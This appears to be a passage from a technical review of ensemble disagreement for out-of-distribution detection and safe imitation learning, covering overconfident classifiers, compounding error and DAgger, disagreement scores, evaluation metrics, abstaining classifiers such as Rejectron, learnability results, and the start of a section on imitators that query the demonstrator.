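# Ensemble Diversity for Anomaly Detection and Safe Imitation Learning

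## What it means for models to disagree about an unfamiliar input

Ensemble disagreement is a signal for detecting inputs that fall outside a machine-learning system's training. An engineer trains several models, called the members of the ensemble, for the same task and compares their outputs on each new input. The system acts on the outputs if they match, but if they differ, it can treat the input as unfamiliar and pass it to a person. Disagreement is how much the members' predictions differ on one input, while diversity is how differently the members behave overall.

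In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trace through the earlier literature the intuition that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Training data constrain every member near the data, but the constraint weakens farther away, so the members can behave differently from one another. Xia and Bouganis add that demonstrations of this effect tend to use toy, low-dimensional data, so it should be tested rather than assumed.

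An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, such as an X-ray of a new disease given to a classifier trained on X-rays of known ones. Far-OOD inputs are clearly different from the training data, such as a street photograph given to the same classifier. Covariate shift is a milder change in which the kinds of inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients while the signs of each disease stay the same.

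Unfamiliar inputs are a problem both for classifiers, which assign inputs to classes, and for imitation learners, which copy the actions of a person or program called the demonstrator. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds* (Fern, Dietterich and colleagues, 2017) presents one research plan for detecting both test inputs that belong to none of the training classes and novel states reached by a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions). A classifier that detects such an input can abstain, which means making no prediction and leaving the case to someone else. An imitation learner that detects a novel state can issue a query, which is a request that the demonstrator choose the action or take over.

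### Confident errors far from the training data

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Because exponentials grow fast, a modest gap between logits can produce a probability close to one. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 0.73, while logits of 20 and 10 give it 0.99995. The calculation does not compare the input with the training data, and the probabilities must sum to one across the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them.

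*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top-class probability of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that similarly high confidence is almost unavoidable for a very common family of networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each logit then changes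 linearly with α at its own rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same linear part in that region.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values are bounded. The networks they tested on ordinary images behaved less extremely but still poorly. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave an average top probability of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on SVHN, a set of house-number digits that belong to none of those classes. Rescaling the softmax after training does not fix the behaviour far from the data, but changing the network can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra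 class and proves that this class outweighs all the original classes far enough from the data.

### How a cloned policy drifts into unseen states

Behaviour cloning is imitation by ordinary supervised learning. An engineer records the states a demonstrator visited and the action taken in each, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. One bad steering command puts the car closer to the edge of the road, where no demonstration went, so the next command is more likely to be bad. Researchers call this compounding error.

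Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε per step, measured on the demonstrator's own states, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic because a first mistake can spoil that step and every later one. The first mistake has a chance of about ε of falling on any given step, so the expected loss is about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about half of T²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a policy that recovers after each mistake would lose an average of 0.1 steps per run. A policy with the same error rate that never recovers loses about 50, and the theorem allows up to 100. Some problems do show quadratic growth,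 so a better proof alone cannot remove the square.

The same paper illustrates the mechanism with two video games. In a racing game whose track floats in space, training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and had no examples of recovering. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of being pressed against one. The cloned policy often ended up in that position and stayed there.

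Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer fits a policy to demonstrations, runs it, records the states it reaches, and has the demonstrator label each state with the correct action. The engineer then adds the labelled states to the data set, refits the policy on all the data so far, and repeats the cycle. On the racing track, with one lap of new data per cycle, the policy no longer fell off at all after 15 cycles. DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε is an error rate on states that the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single error is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the growth can again be quadratic.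 *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error.

DAgger is awkward for safety because the learner must reach a bad state before the demonstrator can label it. Ross and colleagues could put the kart back on the track after each fall. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier formal work on imitation assumes an environment that restarts in this way, which a driving agent with only one car does not have. A disagreement signal is attractive here because it could trigger a query while the state is still recoverable.

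How often error grows quadratically in practice is less settled than the bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error from cloning a deterministic demonstrator grows only linearly in T when training uses the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the demonstrator's action. Their result requires one set of parameters shared across all time steps, and realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers. With a separate policy for each step, their bound is quadratic again, which fits the finding in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that no algorithm can do better than quadratic in the worst case, even if it can actively query the demonstrator. In practice, realizability may be the assumption more likely to fail. *To Distill or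 Decide?* (2025) reports that error grew strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and less strongly for DAgger, and suggests that misspecification, meaning a failure of realizability, matters more than a shortage of samples.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, as with joint positions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator has an error exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrator's states, even though the physical system damps out disturbances if left alone. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space, or more complex policies, can avoid this exponential gap.

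In action chunking, a robot policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several before taking another observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) measured success on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current observation succeeded in 68.9% of trials, and chunking raised this to 89.2%. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old reached 94.0%. Part of the explanation is that an earlier state has had less time to drift from the demonstrations. Another part is that human demonstrators pause and hesitate, which is hard to predict from the current observation alone.

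### Where diversity comes from, and why coverage matters

The easiest way to make an ensemble diverse is to vary the random seed. A deep ensemble, as Xia and Bouganis use the term, consists of neural networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. An engineer can also train each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training set, so that only some members train on a given rare example. Members with different architectures tend to learn different kinds of rule. The training objective can also reward members for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs or for covering different solutions.

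Diversity can also arise without being planned. An action-chunking policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from each earlier one within the chunk's length, and Lazzati and colleagues interpret it as an implicit ensemble of these predictors. On a hard simulated task of hanging a tool, the best policy with a single fixed delay between observation and action succeeded in 51.6% of trials. The chunking policy succeeded in 71.8% when the delay was drawn at random at each step, close to its 75.2% with ordinary chunking. These success rates do not show that the predictors' disagreement would have flagged an unfamiliar state.

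Changing only the random seed may produce very little variety among an ensemble's members. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained small networks from different random starts on two-dimensional data sets and often got strikingly similar classifiers. Identical members agree on every input, including unfamiliar ones. If an objective instead pushes members apart everywhere, they also disagree on familiar inputs, and the detector constantly raises false alarms. The members of a useful ensemble disagree, but only on inputs whose answer the data do not determine.

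An ensemble has coverage if at least one member follows the true rule, and even a large ensemble can lack it. For example, if a hospital's pneumonia patients were all too ill to move, every pneumonia X-ray in the training set would come from a portable scanner and carry that scanner's mark. "Cloudy lungs mean pneumonia" and "the mark means pneumonia" would then fit the data equally well. Ten networks that differ only in their seeds may all learn to rely on the mark because it is the easier pattern, and they would then all misdiagnose a patient with clear lungs and a portable scan. Adding a member that relies on the lungs would expose the ambiguity. If some member follows the true rule, a unanimous answer must be correct; otherwise, agreement shows only that the members share a rule.

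A similar ambiguity to that of the two rules arises in control. In a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner faces two candidate pairs of physical system and demonstrator, with too little data to tell which is real. Each demonstrator's policy stabilises its own system but not the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate neither demonstrator. Any policy the learner picks to imitate them destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors there grow exponentially. An ensemble containing both candidates could at least show that the demonstrations don't determine which is real, whereas two copies of one candidate could not.

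### Scoring disagreement

The usual disagreement score for continuous actions is variance, the average of the squared distances ‖aᵢ − ā‖² between the actions a₁, …, a_M proposed by the M members and their mean ā. If two members steer at −0.8 and +0.8 to avoid an obstacle, the variance is 0.64 and the mean is 0, which steers into the obstacle. Variance depends on units, so a threshold chosen for joint angles can't be reused for gripper forces. Țifrea and colleagues argue that variance measures uncertainty only when the members are samples from some random process, such as resampled data, which excludes members built to satisfy different objectives.

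One option for measuring disagreement between class probabilities is the total variation distance. For predictions p and q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ|p_k − q_k|, which ranges from 0 when the predictions are identical to 1 when no class gets positive probability from both. Țifrea and colleagues average it over all pairs of ensemble members.

Mutual information starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, with natural logarithms throughout. The total entropy is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. The average entropy is the mean of the members' separate entropies. Their difference is the mutual information:

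mutual information = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

The same number equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from each member's prediction to the averaged one, so it is zero exactly when all members predict the same distribution.

Suppose two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over two classes. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy ln 2 = 0.693. Each member's prediction has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the members agree and the mutual information is 0.

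| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row might be a smudged digit that could be either a 1 or a 7, and adding ensemble members would not change the result. The top row is like the example of the two pneumonia rules. Total entropy does not distinguish these cases, which is the reason to use a score that isolates disagreement.

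With K classes, the total entropy cannot exceed ln K, so mutual information cannot exceed ln K minus the members' average entropy. An unfamiliar input that leaves every member unsure therefore scores low on disagreement, however strange it is. In the two-class example, members with an average entropy of 0.6 can have a mutual information of at most 0.093. Xia and Bouganis observed the effect of this limit on large image benchmarks.

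By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, each ReLU member is nearly certain of its prediction very far from the data. The average entropy is then close to zero, so mutual information depends almost entirely on whether the members are certain of different classes. Members that extrapolate in the same direction all make the same error with high confidence.

### The rival detectors

Disagreement has to beat scores that need only one model, since an ensemble of five costs roughly five times the training and computation.

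**Maximum softmax probability**, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class, with low values marking suspect inputs. It can still work when confidence is inflated, as long as unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than ordinary ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, far too high for images outside all ten classes, but the score still separated them well from ordinary test images.

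**Energy** is −ln Σ exp(v_k) over the logits v_k, and higher values indicate more suspect inputs. It depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of (10, 5) and (5, 0) give identical probabilities but energies of about −10 and −5. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), an in-distribution image and an SVHN image had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

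The **Mahalanobis distance** detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to a network's internal features for each class. It then measures how far a new input's features lie from the closest class, accounting for the spread and correlation of the features. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains.

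**Density and reconstruction error** methods do not use class predictions. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution and flags improbable inputs. A reconstruction model learns to compress and rebuild training inputs, then flags any new input it rebuilds badly. Density is hard to estimate for images, and Hein and colleagues cite evidence that generative models can assign high density to inputs from outside their training distribution.

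**Monte Carlo dropout** approximates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, runs the same input through the network many times, and measures how much the outputs vary. Because the passes share almost all their weights, they may be less diverse than separately trained networks.

**Random network distillation** uses a fixed network with random weights as a target. A second network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training data, and its error on a new input is the score. The error should be small near the training data and larger elsewhere, but it is not guaranteed to be large on every unfamiliar input.

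### AUROC and FPR@95

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

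FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the detector's threshold is set to give a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. Papers differ on which class counts as positive. If it is the in-distribution class, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If it is the OOD class, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise false alarms when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Țifrea and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive and report the complement, the true negative rate, for which higher is better.

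AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. For the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, top-class probability separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, which seems good, but the FPR@95 was 0.78. With in-distribution images as the positive class, this means a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of SVHN images.

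Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs but also flags 20% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 19,980 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is correct.

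## Theorems for classifiers that abstain where hypotheses disagree

A score such as AUROC measures a detector only on the OOD inputs that an experimenter chose. Learning theorists have looked for guarantees that a classifier will make few mistakes on any inputs it receives and rarely abstain on familiar ones. Most of their methods abstain on an input when hypotheses (candidate labelling rules) that fit the training data disagree about its label.

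### Predicting only when every consistent hypothesis agrees

The version space is the set of hypotheses, within a chosen class, that label every training example correctly. In the pneumonia example, it contains both the rule about cloudy lungs and the rule about the scanner's mark. If realizability holds and the training labels have no errors, it contains the true rule. The version space then has coverage, so its unanimous answers are correct on OOD inputs as well as familiar ones.

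In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned the idea into a model of online learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know" and receive the true label. If the hypothesis class H is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can track the version space and answer only when its hypotheses agree. Each abstention brings a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The bound holds even if the learner's behaviour affects which inputs arrive, so the model is also relevant to imitators.

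In one of their examples, a certain customer starts a fight whenever he is at a bar, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With 20 regular customers there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times. Memorising the outcome for each group of guests could take 2²⁰ abstentions, about a million.

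However, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. A conjunction is a rule that requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn conjunctions over n conditions with at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues note that a learner that is not allowed to guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million abstentions.

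El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the version with a fixed training set of m examples. Their classifier predicts where all hypotheses in the version space agree and abstains elsewhere. They prove that no strategy guaranteed to avoid errors can accept more inputs, because if two hypotheses in the version space disagree about an input, either might be the true one and any prediction could be wrong.

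For a finite class of |F| hypotheses and m training examples, the classifier accepts at least a fraction 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m of inputs from the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it accepts at least 93%. The bound on the fraction rejected grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, whereas similar bounds in ordinary learning depend only on its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this linear dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

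With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can vanish. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider points on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, one arc per class, with straight lines as the hypotheses. Between any two neighbouring training points, the arc bulges out beyond the segment that joins them. A line can therefore cut off a new point from the rest of its class and still label every training point correctly. However many training points there are, lines in the version space disagree about each new point, so the classifier abstains with probability 1, even though the new points come from the training distribution. If the data instead come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee that the classifier accepts a useful share of inputs.

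They also give a way to check whether all the lines agree without listing them. The engineer adds the new input to the training set with a positive label, then with a negative label instead, and tests each time whether some line separates the classes. If one does in both cases, lines in the version space disagree on the input, and the classifier abstains.

### Few rejections on familiar inputs, few errors on any inputs

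Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tolerate a small error rate in exchange for fewer abstentions. Let P be the distribution of training inputs and Q any distribution of test inputs, while the true rule f stays the same. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. Two quantities measure the result:

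rejection rate on P = probability that an input from P lies outside S

error rate on Q = probability that an input from Q lies in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)

A PQ learner keeps the sum of the two quantities below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in the class. A learner can easily make one of them zero by always abstaining, or the other by never abstaining.

No general limit on rejections under Q is possible, because the classifier may have to abstain on every test input if all of them are unfamiliar. The limit is therefore on P, even though the engineer cares about Q. However, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is zero if the distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap, in which case the limit is trivial.

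The unlabelled test inputs are essential. A classifier trained on finite data usually has some errors, and an adversary who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly. Without information about Q, the only defence is to predict only where all the hypotheses agree, which may mean abstaining almost everywhere. A sample from Q shows where test inputs are crowded together. A wrong prediction on one ambiguous input adds little to the total error, but wrong predictions on a crowd of them add a lot. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each pass as normal alone but look suspicious as a group. The method therefore suits inputs that arrive in batches, or decisions that someone can review later, but not a single decision that cannot wait.

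### Rejectron, step by step

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, searches for damaging disagreements one at a time:

1. Train h so that it makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever c and h differ, and return to step 2.
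4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything still accepted.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training routine. The engineer gives each training input h's label and copies it n + 1 times, gives each accepted test input the opposite of h's label, and fits a classifier to the combined set. Because of the copies, a single disagreement with h on the training data counts for more than all n test inputs together.

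Suppose the hypotheses are intervals on a line, and a number is positive if it lies inside some unknown interval. The training data have negatives at 0, 2, 8 and 10 and positives at 4 and 6, and h labels everything from 4 to 6 positive. An interval from just above 2 to just below 8 fits the data equally well, and differs from h only in the gaps between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 8. If enough test inputs fall in these gaps, Rejectron abstains on them. Everywhere else, all the intervals that fit the data agree, so h is correct.

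The harder case has 100 training numbers, all negative, and an h that labels everything negative. Any interval that fits between two neighbouring training numbers is consistent with the data. For each new number, some consistent hypothesis therefore disagrees with h, so a rule that requires unanimity would abstain on all of them. Suppose that 12 of 100 test inputs fall in one gap, no other gap holds more than 3, and ε is 0.05. An interval around the 12 disagrees with h on 12% of the test inputs, so Rejectron abstains there. Any remaining interval disagrees with h on at most 3%, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops. The true interval must also fit inside a single gap, so h is wrong on at most 3 of the inputs Rejectron accepts.

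The general proof works the same way. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, each candidate disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on accepted inputs. Because the true rule is a candidate, at most a fraction ε of the test inputs are both accepted and misclassified by h. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and only a few classifiers define the rejected region. Since that region also contains none of the n training inputs, a fresh input from P rarely falls into it.

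URejectron, the unsupervised variant, searches for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they differ. Its output works with any separately trained classifier, including one with many classes. However, the search is harder, and some abstentions are needless. In the interval example with positives at 4 and 6, every interval that fits the labels contains 5, so Rejectron never abstains there. URejectron ignores the labels, so it can compare an interval from 4.5 to 5.5 with an empty interval. These agree on all the training inputs and disagree at 5, so URejectron may abstain there if many test inputs lie near 5.

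### The price of the guarantee

The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2 because they can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. A smaller ε in Rejectron means fewer errors but more rounds, and so more abstentions on familiar inputs. If ε balances errors against these abstentions, both rates are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms.

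More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For intervals with δ = 0.05, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs guarantee only that rejections are at most 13% and errors at most 26%. With a million of each, these bounds fall to about 1.5% and 3%.

When training and test distributions match, ordinary learning has an error of order d/n, so halving it takes twice the data, whereas halving the bound for PQ learning takes four times the data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general. For every d, there is a class and a pair of distributions on which the expected sum of rejections and errors is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

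The guarantees weaken further when no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose the best hypothesis has an error rate of η on both the training and the test distribution. On some problems, no algorithm can bring the sum of its error and rejection rates below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. Rejectron attains the same order, √η, if the engineer knows η in advance, but with much larger constants. Its guarantee allows an error rate of 2√(2η) + 2η and a rejection rate of 4√(2η), plus terms that shrink with more data. For η = 2%, these come to 44% and 80%, which is almost no guarantee.

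Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as guessing gender from faces when the training data under-represent dark-skinned people. Even with low overall error, the classifier could abstain on them far more often than on others. They recommend collecting better data instead.

### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, natural and adversarial. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the natural set was capitals of the same letters. For the other half of the adversarial set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel.

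The experiments used the simplest version of URejectron, which trained one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on those that looked most like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets and made few errors on the inputs it accepted. SelectiveNet, a neural classifier that uses only the training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the capitals. Its error rate was 77% on the adversarial test because it had no means of detecting the repetition. The comparison supports using unlabelled test inputs against an adversary, but the natural test did not require them. The experiments also do not test Rejectron's repeated search for disagreeing classifiers, since a single training-versus-test model replaced it.

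Such a model can fail on other problems. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points on a circle. The hypotheses are straight boundaries through the centre, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine the labels of v and −v, so the classifier should abstain on the new pair. But any line through the centre puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no hypothesis can separate the new pair from the old one. Rejectron can abstain on the new pair because two boundaries can agree on u and −u and still disagree on v and −v.

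### Why no detector works for every kind of OOD input

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a learner trained only on in-distribution data that must classify familiar inputs and flag out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. They call the task learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible performance as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. If the distributions are unrestricted, the task is not learnable for any non-trivial hypothesis class.

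The proof relies on overlap between familiar and OOD inputs. Suppose that a tenth of familiar inputs look exactly like a tenth of OOD inputs. The best detector accepts these ambiguous inputs when OOD inputs are rare and flags them when OOD inputs are common. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so they don't show which case holds, and the learner produces the same detector in both. As the share of OOD inputs grows, the risk of any fixed detector changes linearly, but the lowest achievable risk follows a bent curve because the best detector changes. No fixed detector can therefore achieve the lowest risk at every share of OOD inputs.

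Even without the overlap, detection is not learnable if the class has finite VC dimension and its hypotheses can accept unlimited numbers of distinct inputs, although finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary classification. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images.

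*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a score that needs no threshold, and concludes that no detector will work in all settings. It also identifies cases where detection can succeed. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single hypothesis can be nearly optimal on both the familiar inputs and every OOD distribution that might accompany them. Far-OOD images are more likely to meet such conditions than near-OOD ones.

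In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case.

These theorems do not contradict those for PQ learning because the tasks differ. A PQ learner receives a sample of the test inputs, and it does not have to flag an OOD input if it predicts the label correctly. PQ learning also assumes that every test input has a correct label under the same rule as in training, which is not true of a photograph of something outside all the known classes.

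### Faster algorithms and their limits

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting hypothesis for any labelled data set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. The Slice-and-Dice algorithm of Kalai and Kanade needs only a less powerful routine. It trains a classifier and splits the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to pick out test inputs while almost never picking a training input, and it abstains on whatever they pick. In the example on the circle, the split puts u and −u in different parts, and a line can then separate u from its new neighbour.

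Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this one-sided learning, which allows almost no errors of one type. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also solve the long-open problem of efficiently learning DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or".

Assumptions about the training data can make the computation easier. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a PQ learner for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the input space with one flat boundary. It works when the training inputs are Gaussian, for any distribution of test inputs. For a fixed accuracy parameter ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of input dimensions, though the exponent grows with log(1/ε).

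A seemingly easier goal is to accept or reject the test set as a whole. Such a learner must accept if the training and test distributions match, and must have low test error whenever it accepts. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions on the distributions, this is no easier than PQ learning. When the learner rejects a test set, it has distinguished a batch of test inputs from a batch of training inputs. They use this to build a rule that distinguishes single inputs barely better than chance, then combine many such rules to divide the input space into regions. The final classifier abstains in regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs. Elsewhere it uses the learner's hypotheses, except in regions with so few test inputs that errors there add little to the test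 error.

It follows that halfspaces are hard to learn in both settings without assumptions about the training data. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an efficient PQ learner that can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it receives the test set.

### What fails for flexible neural networks

The rejection guarantee is useful only if the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class is small relative to the number of examples n. If the class contains networks that can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, Rejectron can find one in its first round that matches h on every training input and contradicts it on every test input. It then abstains on the whole test set, even if the test inputs come from the training distribution. In this case d is at least 2n, so a bound of order √(d/n) on the rejection rate exceeds 1.

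A smaller hypothesis class may exclude the true rule, which breaks realizability and adds the √η penalty. It can also make detection unlearnable. For a single familiar class, a finite set of possible inputs and no overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if the hypothesis class contains almost every possible classifier.

Network training is also not guaranteed to find the most damaging disagreement. If the search misses it, Rejectron stops too early and the error bound no longer holds. The theorems apply even less to an ordinary deep ensemble, which does not search for disagreements. Five networks trained from different random seeds are only five samples from the version space and may not cover it.

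Practical versions therefore restrict which disagreements count. The Detectron, introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), adapts Rejectron to neural networks. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) keeps a fixed embedding, a network's internal representation of each input, and admits only final layers whose output changes at a limited rate across it. All admissible hypotheses must then agree on inputs close to a labelled example, so unanimity is possible again. The method's reliability depends on the embedding. If the embedding places scans of a new disease close to healthy scans, every admissible hypothesis may agree on the wrong label.

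## Theorems for imitators that ask when plausible demonstrators differ

Besides compounding error, an imitator must handle a human demonstrator who may act partly at random. One surprising action then rules out few models of the demonstrator, so an engineer cannot shrink a version space by eliminating every model that mispredicts an action. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues instead weight the models by how well they have predicted the demonstrator. Their imitator asks for help when the models it still considers plausible differ. It learns while acting in an environment that never resets.

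### How disagreement becomes a chance of asking

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of demonstrator models. Each model π gives a probability for every action after any history, and has a prior weight w(π). The prior weights sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the chosen action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. The result is the posterior:

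w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × product of π(action | earlier history) over the steps on which the demonstrator acted

The imitator's own actions do not count, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

The imitator then ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. The model ranked n belongs to it if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + … + wₙ)

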